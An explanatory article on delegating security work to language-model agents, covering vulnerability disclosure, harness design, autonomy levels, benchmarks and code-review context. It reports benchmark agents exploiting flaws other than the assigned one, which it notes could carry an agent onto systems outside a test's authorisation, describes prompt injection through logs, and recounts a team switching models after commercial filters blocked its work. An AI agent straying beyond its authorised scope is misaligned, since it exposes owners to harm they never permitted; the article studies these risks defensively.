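# Language models as security tools: what to delegate, how to contain it and who must approve it

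## Security work and the ways a language model takes part in it

Computer security is the work of stopping people from using software, machines and data in ways the owners have not permitted. Much of it concerns *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something not permitted, such as reading another user's files or running a program on someone else's computer. Most of the rest involves dealing with attacks already under way or testing whether defences work.

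Language models, the programs behind assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, now take part in all of this work. A language model takes in text and produces text. Program code, error messages and server logs are all text, so security teams can give a model much of their reading and writing. They can also connect it to tools, so that its output can start programs or change settings. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Whether a team can let an agent run code unsupervised, and how far it can rely on the model's output, depends on the job and on how much harm a mistake would do.

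### The life of a vulnerability

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. They began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs contained in web pages. After twenty minutes, according to Anthropic, the model reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. If an attacker can put data into that block before the program uses it again, the program treats the data as its own and, in the worst case, runs the attacker's code.

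Here a model made the *discovery*. A person can also make it, as can a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Sometimes a person and a model share the credit, as with Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that lets any ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. According to its finders' Copy Fail page, a human researcher had the idea of where to look, and an AI tool then followed that idea through a whole section of the kernel in about an hour.

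A report of a flaw is worth little until someone can trigger it. A *proof of concept* is an input or program that shows a reported vulnerability is real by triggering it. For a browser, this may be a few lines of script that cause a crash. An exploit also uses the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, which can take far more work. One Anthropic researcher reproduced the Firefox flaw in the latest version of the browser on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), and two colleagues then confirmed it.

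Checks like these are the first part of *triage*, which means deciding whether a report or alert is real, how serious it is and what to do first. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps people who find vulnerabilities work with software makers. Its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns this checking to the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product, and to any outside coordinator. Anthropic's researchers still checked their findings first, to spare Mozilla false reports. Mozilla's engineers then checked them again, and small test cases made this quick, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. Later, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each item, which moved most of the work to Mozilla.

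Mozilla rates a flaw's severity by its symptoms, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. A memory error such as a use-after-free gets a "high" rating if normal behaviour, like visiting a web page, can trigger it, "moderate" if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps, and "low" for something like a safe crash. The engineers generally assume that an attacker could exploit the flaw with enough effort, so they spend their time on repairs rather than on building an exploit to check.

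Triage requires some knowledge that is not in the code. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most bugs sent to the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs that the senders mistook for security bugs because they did not know the kernel's threat model, which sets out which users and inputs the kernel trusts and which it must defend against. A threat model is one part of *system context*, which is what one must know about a system beyond the code in view: its other components, configuration, users, trust boundaries and purpose.

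Whoever finds a flaw then reports it to the vendor and, as a rule, to nobody else. Anthropic's team filed the flaw in Bugzilla, Mozilla's issue tracker, with a description and a candidate fix that Claude had written and the team had checked. This is usually called coordinated disclosure, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines as "a process for reducing adversary advantage" until a remedy is in place. The period of secrecy, or embargo, gives the vendor a head start. It is less useful if other people are likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and models make that more likely. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the Linux developers now tell people in their documentation to treat AI-assisted reports as public, because several researchers tend to find the same flaws at once.

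The vendor is responsible for the *fix*, or patch, even if someone else writes the first draft. Mozilla's engineers decide what goes into Firefox, and they began adding fixes within hours of Anthropic first contacting them. In CERT/CC's scheme, the reporter's role at this stage is to confirm that the fix works.

*Release* came on 24 February 2026 with Firefox 148. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for that version lists each flaw's impact rating, reporter and CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Mozilla credits several use-after-free flaws in the JavaScript engine to seven named people "using Claude from Anthropic". The detailed bug reports normally stay private for several more months because they would help attackers target users who have not yet updated.

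A fix protects no one until the last step, *installation*. CERT/CC calls whoever installs it the deployer. For a browser at home that is the user, and in a company it is usually the IT department. With Linux the chain is longer. Greg KH (2026), a member of the kernel's security team, wrote in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that the team's role ends once a fix reaches the main copy of the kernel, which Linus Torvalds maintains, and that the team makes no announcements. The makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions that people actually install, must then pick up the fix and pass it on, and the operator of each server must apply it. Attackers can move faster than that. CyberInsider reported that they were using Copy Fail one day after its publication, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May 2026 to deal with it.

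### Alerts, incidents and authorised tests

Many security teams look after *live systems* and never hunt for unknown flaws. Live systems are in use, so a mistaken action affects real users or data. Monitoring software watches them and raises an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern, such as a login from a country where the company has no staff or a laptop contacting an address with a bad reputation. An analyst looks up the user, the machine and its recent activity, then closes the alert or passes it on. Often the explanation is innocent (the employee is on holiday), and it is difficult to go through hundreds of such alerts without dismissing a real threat.

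If the alert is real, it becomes an incident. The responders work out how the intruder got in and what they reached. They cut off the affected machines and accounts, remove whatever the intruder left behind and bring the service back. These aims conflict. Switching a machine off stops the intruder, but it may destroy the evidence in its memory and take down a service customers depend on.

The third job is penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. The permission sets out which systems the testers may touch, when, and by what methods. A tester may type the same commands as a criminal, so a tester who strays onto a machine outside the agreed list has a legal problem as well as a technical one.

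### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, feeds it information and controls which of its actions go ahead. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) calls this layer the scaffold and sorts the tools that coding agents commonly have into those for reading, searching, editing and executing code.

The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, which is short structured text that names a tool and what to use it on. The harness checks the call against its rules, carries it out and adds the result to the record. It then sends the updated record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it. Zhou, Chai and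 colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that production harnesses limit steps, cost and time because such a loop can run indefinitely.

Suppose a browser crashes while loading a test page. AddressSanitizer, a tool that monitors how a program uses memory, stopped the browser when it accessed memory it had already freed, and printed the line of code responsible. The harness passes this output to the model with instructions to find the cause and write a smaller test. The model requests the source file, and the harness checks that the file is in a folder the model may read before returning its text. The code suggests that a script can delete a list while the browser is still working through it, so the model writes a ten-line script that does this and requests a run. The harness loads the script in a fresh copy of the browser on an isolated machine, but the browser doesn't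 crash. After receiving this result, the model requests a second file, which shows that the browser frees the memory only during a later clean-up. The model adds a line to force the clean-up and requests another run. This time the browser crashes in the same place as it did originally, and the model writes its report.

The model's first guess was wrong, and testing it in the browser exposed the error. The browser behaves the same no matter how confident the model's reasoning sounds. Mozilla built its own bug-hunting harness around this ability to write and run tests. The model never opened a file or started a browser itself. It wrote requests that the harness carried out, so whoever controls the harness can refuse a request, whatever the model has concluded.

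### Three levels of involvement

How much harm a wrong answer does depends a great deal on what stands between the answer and the system. It helps to separate three levels:

- The model advises. It explains an alert or a piece of code, and a person decides what to do about it, if anything.
- The model proposes an action that a person carries out. It writes the exact command or patch, and a person runs or applies it.
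- The model acts. It issues the command as a tool call, and the harness carries it out.

Suppose a company adopts a new backup service, so one of its servers starts sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address every night, and the model wrongly classifies this as theft. If the model only advises, an analyst reads the mistaken explanation, asks a colleague and loses half an hour. If it proposes, the analyst receives a firewall command that blocks the address. The analyst can still catch the mistake before running the command, but may paste it in without checking at the end of a long shift. If the model acts, it blocks the address immediately. The backups stop, and people might not notice until they need one.

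The error is the same each time, but the cases differ in how many people have a chance to catch it before it takes effect and how much there is to undo afterwards. An agent that is wrong about one server can also apply the same mistake to two hundred before anyone has read the first log entry. Because each result feeds the next step of the loop, the agent may then build on its own mistake. For example, when the backup program is cut off, it tries one address after another, which the model may take as further evidence of an intruder.

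This ordering assumes that people check the model's advice. Someone who follows it without checking has in effect moved the model up a level. If the model wrongly labels a theft harmless and the analyst closes the alert on that basis, the theft goes uninvestigated even though the model only gave advice.

Each action has its own level, so one job can involve several levels. In the Firefox work, Claude acted when it tested inputs that might crash the browser and proposed when it wrote a patch, while people filed the report.

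### Limits on what an agent can do

Four terms describe the main ways of containing an agent and the main way of subverting one.

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what running code can read, change and connect to. For instance, Mozilla runs its bug-hunting agents on temporary virtual machines, so a destructive command would mostly damage a machine that will soon be deleted. Many sandboxes also have an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations, commands or tools, and block everything else.

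*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts alerts has to read logs but doesn't need a password that lets it delete them. Withholding that password shrinks the *blast radius*, which is everything someone could damage or expose by misusing the agent or its credentials.

*Prompt injection* is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence that an outsider has hidden in a source file or a web page. Security work is highly exposed to this because attackers write much of what a security team has to read, from malicious programs to fraudulent emails.

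An *approval gate* is a point where an action waits until a person or an automatic check allows it. The operator can usually set gates for some tools or tasks and let others run without them. An agent that stops at a gate is still at the third level, because the harness runs the command as soon as someone approves it, but the pause restores some of the second level's protection.

The third level becomes *unsupervised execution* when commands or code chosen by a model run without a person approving each one or watching as they run. That might be sensible in the crash example, since the worst likely outcome is a ruined temporary machine. It is a much harder decision for the agent with access to the company firewall.

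## Choosing which security tasks to give a model

An agent can be safe to use unsupervised on a browser crash but not on a firewall. A team can ask four questions to tell such tasks apart before it chooses a model.

### Four questions about a task

Security tasks suit a model better when someone can easily check the results. An input that crashes a browser is easy to check because a machine can run it again. Confirming that an alert is harmless takes much longer, since the analyst has to repeat most of the investigation. The check also has to catch the mistakes that matter, and existing tests may not be enough, because a fix can pass all of them and still leave an attacker another way in. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the model saves time only if people stop checking.

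Whether to give a model a task depends partly on whether the team can undo the action and its consequences, and on how soon someone would notice a mistake. An administrator can delete a bad firewall rule in seconds, but can't go back and make the backups that the rule prevented. An employee whose laptop loses its connection will phone the help desk within minutes, whereas backups can fail without anyone noticing.

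Before giving a model a task, the team should check whether the model will read material an attacker can write. Besides emails and web pages, this includes server logs, which contain whatever a stranger typed into the user-name box, and most source code, which usually includes libraries by people unknown to the company. For any such task, the team should assume, to be safe, that a prompt injection will eventually succeed, and judge the task by the worst thing an attacker could do with the agent's tools.

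The access a task requires determines how much harm the model could do. An agent that reads suspicious emails and has no tools can at most mislead its reader, whereas one that can also send email could forward the company's correspondence to a stranger. Splitting the task sometimes limits the access the model needs. For example, a model with no control over the network can read logs and send requests to a small ordinary program that accepts only one kind, such as blocking a single address for an hour.

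The answers determine which of the three levels of involvement fits the task. The model can act if the worst outcome is tolerable and either a machine can check the result or someone can quickly undo it. If the worst outcome is not tolerable but a person can judge a finished command or patch in reasonable time, the model should propose, or act behind an approval gate. If a person could judge the answer only by redoing the work, the model should advise, and the team should treat its answer as one opinion.

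| Task | Cheap to check? | Possible to undo? | Attacker-written material? | Access needed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining unfamiliar code | Partly, by reading or running the code | Nothing to undo | Only in outside code | Reading one code repository | Advises |
| Looking for flaws and testing them on an isolated copy | Yes, the input triggers the flaw or it doesn't | Yes, by deleting the machine | Sometimes | Source code and a temporary machine | Acts, unsupervised |
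| Writing a security fix | Partly, since tests miss some errors | Yes, until release | Sometimes, in the bug report | A separate copy of the code | Proposes |
| Sorting alerts | No, for the alerts it dismisses | Partly, since lost time stays lost | Yes | Reading logs | Advises |
| Examining a suspicious email or file | Partly | Nothing to undo | Yes, all of it | The item itself, with no network connection | Advises |
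| Cutting one laptop off the network | Yes, by asking its user | Yes, in minutes | Yes | Permission to isolate listed laptops | Acts, up to a fixed number of laptops |
| Attacking a live system in a penetration test | Yes, for each finding | Not always | Yes | Network connections and perhaps passwords | Acts behind an approval gate |
| Changing a firewall rule | No, the effects appear elsewhere | The rule can go, but the outage has happened | Usually | Control over traffic for many systems | Proposes |

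The model can rank alerts for an analyst, but the analyst decides which ones to close. The analyst makes that decision even though the model only reads data, because nobody has a reason to reopen an alert that the model wrongly dismissed.

Isolating a laptop and changing a firewall rule both block traffic, and the model may be equally likely to be wrong about either. But isolating a laptop affects one user, who will complain at once, while a firewall rule can affect people and programs its author has never heard of. A narrower rule affects fewer of them, so it could move up a level. For example, an agent allowed to block one address for one hour on a visitors' wireless network can do little damage by acting alone.

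### What current models can do

A model's skill at a task determines whether the task is worth delegating, but not how much freedom the model should have. Results from spring 2026 are already out of date.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. Security professionals typically need about 20 hours to finish it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. It also completed Cooling Tower,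 a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Unlike The Last Ones, which has a route planted for the attacker to find, the AI Security Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate way in and has stronger security controls, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's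 fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

A range tests a whole intrusion, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests one difficult part of it, turning a proof of concept into a working exploit. The benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. The researchers hide a secret string that the agent can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. The agent has two hours to retrieve the string. Another agent then reads the record of the run to check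 that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. The researchers had turned off standard defences on the targets, such as loading a program at unpredictable memory addresses. When they turned the defences back on and reran the solved tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The six-hour limit per task also held back Mythos Preview, which was still producing new exploits near the end, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after half an hour.

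Those scores leave out runs in which the agent got the secret string through a flaw other than the assigned one, which happened 69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5. Usually the agent had found an easier flaw near the assigned one, but in some runs it concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and searched elsewhere. Finding other flaws is a valuable skill, but in a penetration test the same habit could take an agent onto a system the owner had not authorized it to test.

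Scores had risen sharply by the autumn. OpenAI reported 42.4% on ExploitGym for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the company's specialised GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5% in November, and that users need OpenAI's approval to access it. The comparison with May is rough, because OpenAI ran the Astra and Sol tests itself and a different harness or budget can change a score.

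Some older benchmarks have become too easy to be informative. Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on some tests, although Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company worried that contamination, meaning test material in the model's training data, had inflated the result. So OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

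Models perform less evenly in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in the top category, "elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human judgments of difficulty are a poor guide to what a model can solve.

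Safety filters may also prevent a team from using the skill these tests measure. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Defenders run into the same filters. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, tried to analyse an intrusion with commercial models, but they blocked the attack commands in its logs. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). It is therefore worth testing a model on real examples of the work before relying on it, and before an emergency.

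### What a benchmark success means for an ordinary company

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model had its safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Its twelve successes therefore do not mean that anyone with a subscription can break into any company. The lack of defenders may matter most, because an agent that tries thousands of things over fifteen hours produces a lot of unusual activity, some of which should set off alerts on a monitored network.

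In other respects an ordinary company is an easier target than Zero Energy, whose designers followed many recommended practices. Many real networks contain forgotten servers and passwords that former employees still know, and an intruder with a stolen password may not need an exploit at all. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks and said that none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). ExploitGym gives the agent a known flaw and the source code. Attackers on a company's own software often lack these, but much of what a company runs is open-source code whose flaws and fixes anyone can read.

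Cheaper models are also gaining this kind of skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the security firm Forescout tested 50 models and found that all could complete basic vulnerability research and half could write a working exploit. A year earlier, 93% had failed at writing exploits. Forescout sells security products, so it benefits when the threat looks serious, but its finding is consistent with the rise in scores on ExploitGym.

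The scores have a narrower use for a team deciding what to delegate. On both ExploitGym and the ranges, the agent can tell whether it has succeeded and can try again after a failure. The same is true when it looks for flaws on an isolated copy of a system, so strong scores are good evidence that a model will be useful for that task. They are much weaker evidence that it will be useful for judging alerts, where an innocent explanation may depend on an employee's holiday plans and nothing on the screen confirms the right answer. The scores also don't show how much an agent would break while pursuing its goal, which matters a great deal on a live system.

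### Whether defenders have time to ask

The table reserves most changes to live systems for people. Many practitioners think this is too slow, and they have fresh evidence.

On 16 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described exploit_agent, a program that an attacker had left on an exposed server. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the program compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, uses language models to identify the repaired flaw, then writes and runs an exploit, all without human involvement. As of its previous quarterly report, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this sort. The server also held victims' data, but the attacker may have obtained some of it with password-guessing scripts, which were also on the server, rather than with the automated exploits.

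Google's report also covers two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Three days after that, a campaign that probably also relied on models began hitting hundreds of organisations. Within minutes of breaking into one of them, the attacker gained a domain administrator account, which controls a whole Windows network. An earlier Google report described attackers whose agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

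CISA issued an alert on 30 November about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets language models carry out the steps of an attack. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA found attackers using these frameworks rely on the same techniques and vulnerabilities as before, but move faster and reach more organisations. CISA also called for faster containment and advance authorisation, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid Security, told Zurier that attackers working at machine speed have the advantage over defenders who govern access at human speed. His company would benefit if customers agreed, but an attacker who can gain domain administrator rights within minutes is a real problem for a team whose analyst is asleep.

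The opposing advice is to keep agents away from anything important. CISA and partner governments tell organisations to begin with low-risk uses, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose agent crashes a server by mistake can move on to the next target, but a defender whose agent does the same has taken down its own company's service. Chismon does not reject agents on this ground, and the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says defenders can still do much to make use of them.

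Both arguments treat defence as one activity. It consists of many actions, and human speed limits only some of them.

Containment is the clearest example of a task where speed matters. Once an intruder has a foothold, defenders may have only minutes to cut off the machine, disable the account and cancel its open sessions. Waiting for approval can give the intruder time to take over the whole network. But fast containment doesn't always require a model. A fixed rule can isolate any laptop that starts copying the password database, and it works the same way every time. A model becomes useful when the evidence is ambiguous, such as unusual activity on an administrator's account that might be maintenance. It also brings a new risk, because someone who can write misleading log entries might get it to cut off machines the company needs. Limiting how many machines it may isolate, and listing those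 it must never touch, would reduce the damage.

Patching takes hours or days. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to patch in hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and the PaperCut exploits and the attacks on Copy Fail show why. Approving an update takes a person only a few minutes. More of the delay tends to come from finding out which machines run the software, testing the new version and arranging a time to restart them. An agent could do much of the finding and testing without permission to install anything. Faster patching would not have saved PaperCut's first victims, because attackers were exploiting the flaws in late August, before they became public. A company could have protected itself by keeping its print server off the internet, a decision to make months earlier, without time pressure.

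People also read slowly, so an analyst with hundreds of alerts may not reach the important one until the afternoon. A model that puts it at the top of the list saves those hours without touching the network. The Zero Energy runs suggest how useful those hours can be. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, so a defender who noticed the attack in the first hour would have had time to phone a colleague before acting. That time would be lost if the attack started on a Friday night when nobody was looking.

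Removing the intruder's files and rebuilding servers can usually wait until responders have contained the attack. Both may destroy evidence. A few hours' delay does little harm once the intruder has lost access, so the attackers' speed is not a reason to give these tasks to an agent.

The speed argument therefore justifies automating a short list of containment steps, most of which someone can reverse in minutes. People who favor caution can accept many of these steps by their own standard, because waiting is also risky. Someone loses an hour of work if their laptop is isolated unnecessarily, but a delay might let an intruder become domain administrator.

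The hard cases are actions that are urgent and difficult to reverse, such as disconnecting a hospital's records server or the controls of a water plant. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos described to Zurier someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at two in the morning and has to work out what can be disconnected without interrupting the supply. A faster model could not work this out if nobody had recorded which pumps depend on which machines. The engineers who run the plant can make most of these decisions in advance by listing what an agent may disconnect by itself, what the person on duty may disconnect, and what must stay connected until an engineer arrives.

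## Giving the model enough knowledge of the system

Someone deciding what to disconnect in an emergency needs to know what depends on it. Similarly, in code review, whether a piece of code is a vulnerability often depends on facts that are not in the file, so a model that reads only the file has to guess.

### Why one file is often not enough

Suppose a program contains this function:

```
def get_invoice(number):
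    return database.find("invoices", number)
```

A function returns the invoice with a given number without checking who is asking. At an accounting firm, a nightly job calls the function with numbers from the firm's own database and prints the results. Nobody outside the firm can choose a number, so the missing check does no harm. An online shop uses the same function on its website and takes the number from the web address. A customer looking at invoice 1041 can change the number in the address to 1042 and read a stranger's name and purchases.

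To judge the function, a reviewer has to know who controls the number. The reviewer also has to know what code ran earlier, because it might already have compared the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer. How the site is deployed affects the risk, since the flaw is much less serious if only the finance department's computers can reach the site. The reviewer needs the business rule as well, because showing invoice 1042 is correct if the customers are branches of one company whose managers should see each other's invoices.

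*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One function sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from software inside a virtual machine. Libvirt allows some users to connect with read-only rights, and its other functions for changing settings reject those users. This one didn't, so a read-only user could set the wait to zero and disrupt the service. Every line of the function was correct, so a reviewer could see the flaw only by knowing how the neighbouring functions behaved.

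For this reason, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) has the model report several possible problems and the assumption behind each, rather than give a yes or no on each function. For example, the model could usefully report that the invoice function is safe only if the caller has already checked the invoice's owner. Someone can then look up that one fact, although a team that works this way has more findings to go through.

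### Five ways of supplying context

The simplest method is to give the model the whole repository, meaning all the project's code and the files stored with it, which takes almost no preparation. A model reads text as tokens, pieces of roughly three-quarters of a word, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Haubris (2026) points out in *Large Workflows with Local LLMs* that the leading models have windows large enough to hold an entire project. But an operating system is far too big to fit, and models are more likely to overlook something in the middle of a long input. The team also pays for the model to read a lot of code unrelated to security.

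In a file-by-file review, the harness gives the model one file at a time, with the same question for each. This covers every file, and the cost grows in proportion to the amount of code. The method is weak at finding flaws that span several files, such as the one in libvirt. It also produces false alarms when the check that makes a function safe is in another file.

An agent can instead search for what it needs, opening files and following calls between them. This suits flaws that span files, and it can be cheap if the agent guesses well which files to open. But it may never open the file that matters. *VulContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of 111 known flaws from 83 repositories, separately scores the code an agent looked at and the code it named as relevant, because an agent can find the right lines and fail to recognise them. Thorough searching also costs money. *LLM-based Vulnerability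 Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Anthropic's Claude Code about 21, and that Codex raised far fewer false alarms.

Ordinary programs can do part of the searching. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can produce a call graph, a map of which functions call which. The harness can use this map to give the model a function together with its callers and the functions it calls. The analysis takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but someone has to set it up for each programming language. It can miss connections that exist only while the program runs, for instance when a setting determines which function the program calls. A call graph also doesn't show what the owners wanted the code to do.

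A written threat model gives the language model some knowledge of the system's purpose. Someone who knows the system has to spend hours writing it, and it goes out of date. If it wrongly says that only staff can reach a page, the language model may dismiss a real flaw there.

A record of a project's past flaws is also useful. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, describes a tool called Security Context that turns earlier vulnerabilities and fixes into notes for an agent. The notes come from a remote server, whose operator could learn which project someone is investigating. For unpublished research, PentesterLab prefers to download the notes once or generate them locally.

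These methods work better together. The Antaeus harness ranks a project's functions by their likely relevance to security, then gives the model each high-ranking function with the code it calls and a summary of what the application does and whom it trusts. Armillotta and colleagues tried it on 35 projects, each with one known flaw in its access rules or its protection of information. With Claude Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 20 of the 35 flaws. It found 13 without the surrounding code and 11 without the summary. The same model found 9 when it saw each function alone. Claude agents that searched on their own found between 5 and 13, and they examined only some of the functions even when the researchers gave them the ranked list.

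It also produced 1,732 other findings, or about 87 for each of the 20 flaws it found. Some of these may be real but unrecorded flaws, since the researchers counted only the known one in each project, but a team would still have a lot to read.

### OpenAnt: dividing code into units and checking each finding

OpenAnt is an open-source system that uses program analysis to decide what a model should read. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, describe six stages:

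1. An ordinary program extracts every function and builds a call graph.
2. It looks for entry points, the functions that accept input from outside, and discards everything that no entry point leads to. It bundles each remaining function with the functions it calls, normally three levels deep, to make a unit that a model can read by itself.
3. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 explores the code around each unit and keeps those that look exploitable from outside.
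4. Claude Opus 4 works out what each unit does, where its input comes from and what could go wrong.
5. The model takes the role of a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator's password. It has to try several approaches, and an attack counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker.
6. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a test for each surviving finding, and OpenAnt runs it in a temporary sandbox for up to two minutes. If the test itself breaks, the model can correct it, up to three times.

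Korda and Evron ran OpenAnt on eight open-source projects, including WordPress and the encryption library OpenSSL.

| What remained | All eight projects | OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the code | 64,132 | 15,232 |
| Units reachable from an entry point | 2,281 | 390 |
| Units that looked exploitable from outside | 586 | 49 |
| Findings the model flagged | 376 | 28 |
| Findings that survived the simulated attack | 190 | 3 |
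| Findings the tests reproduced | 144 | 1 |

The exercise cost $1,461. Nearly three-quarters of that went on the third stage, in which the agent explores the code. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the reachability filter.

The filter that saves this money could also hide a flaw, because no model examines the code behind an entry point that the filter fails to recognise. Many of the signs it looks for, such as labels that mark a function as the handler for a web page, come from web frameworks. OpenSSL is a library whose functions other programs call directly, so the filter may have discarded OpenSSL code that an attacker can reach.

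The simulated attacker is also part of the system context, and OpenAnt's designers chose it in advance. An outsider with a browser suits a public website but not a company worried about dishonest administrators. OpenAnt is for cases in which outside input reaches a dangerous operation, and Korda and Evron exclude flaws that come from missing limits, broken protocol rules or interactions between several components. OpenAnt's tests show that an attack works in an environment the model built, so someone still has to check whether real installations have the same settings.

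### The phpIPAM test

In July 2026 PentesterLab reported a test that compared broad coverage with an agent's own judgment. Eddie Zhang, a security researcher, knew of a flaw in phpIPAM, a web program for tracking the addresses on a network. The flaw let a logged-in user make the server run PHP files already on its disk. It had no public patch or description, so no model could have read about it.

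In Zhang's tests, Semgrep, a scanner that compares code with written rules, missed the flaw. The autonomous agent Strix also missed it after running for almost 12 hours and using 60 million tokens. Leading commercial models found it in only some attempts. A model on a local machine found it every time, using a simple harness that went through the repository file by file. This took 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix used, but the extra cost was mainly electricity because the model ran locally. According to PentesterLab, almost every model found the flaw once the review reached the right file.

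The result shows that an agent can work for half a day and still miss something that a plain reading would have caught, but it doesn't show how often that happens. This flaw was visible in a single file, which favours a file-by-file review. Testing on the libvirt flaw might have reversed the ranking of the two approaches. Zhang also knew the answer before the test began. A harness that flagged something in every file would find every flaw, so this harness's success means little without a count of its false alarms.

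A later run removes one of these doubts, because the same harness found a previously unknown flaw in myVesta, a control panel for web servers, within eight hours. OSV's *CVE-2026-12195*, the public record of the flaw, links to the original write-up on the blog of Project Black, a security firm.

A company could not have told from a correct finding in phpIPAM alone whether it was exposed. An attacker needs access to the program's API, the interface through which other programs use it. NVD's *CVE-2026-12194 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, describes the API as off by default, and only the company knows whether someone turned it on.

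### Code length, distance and added context

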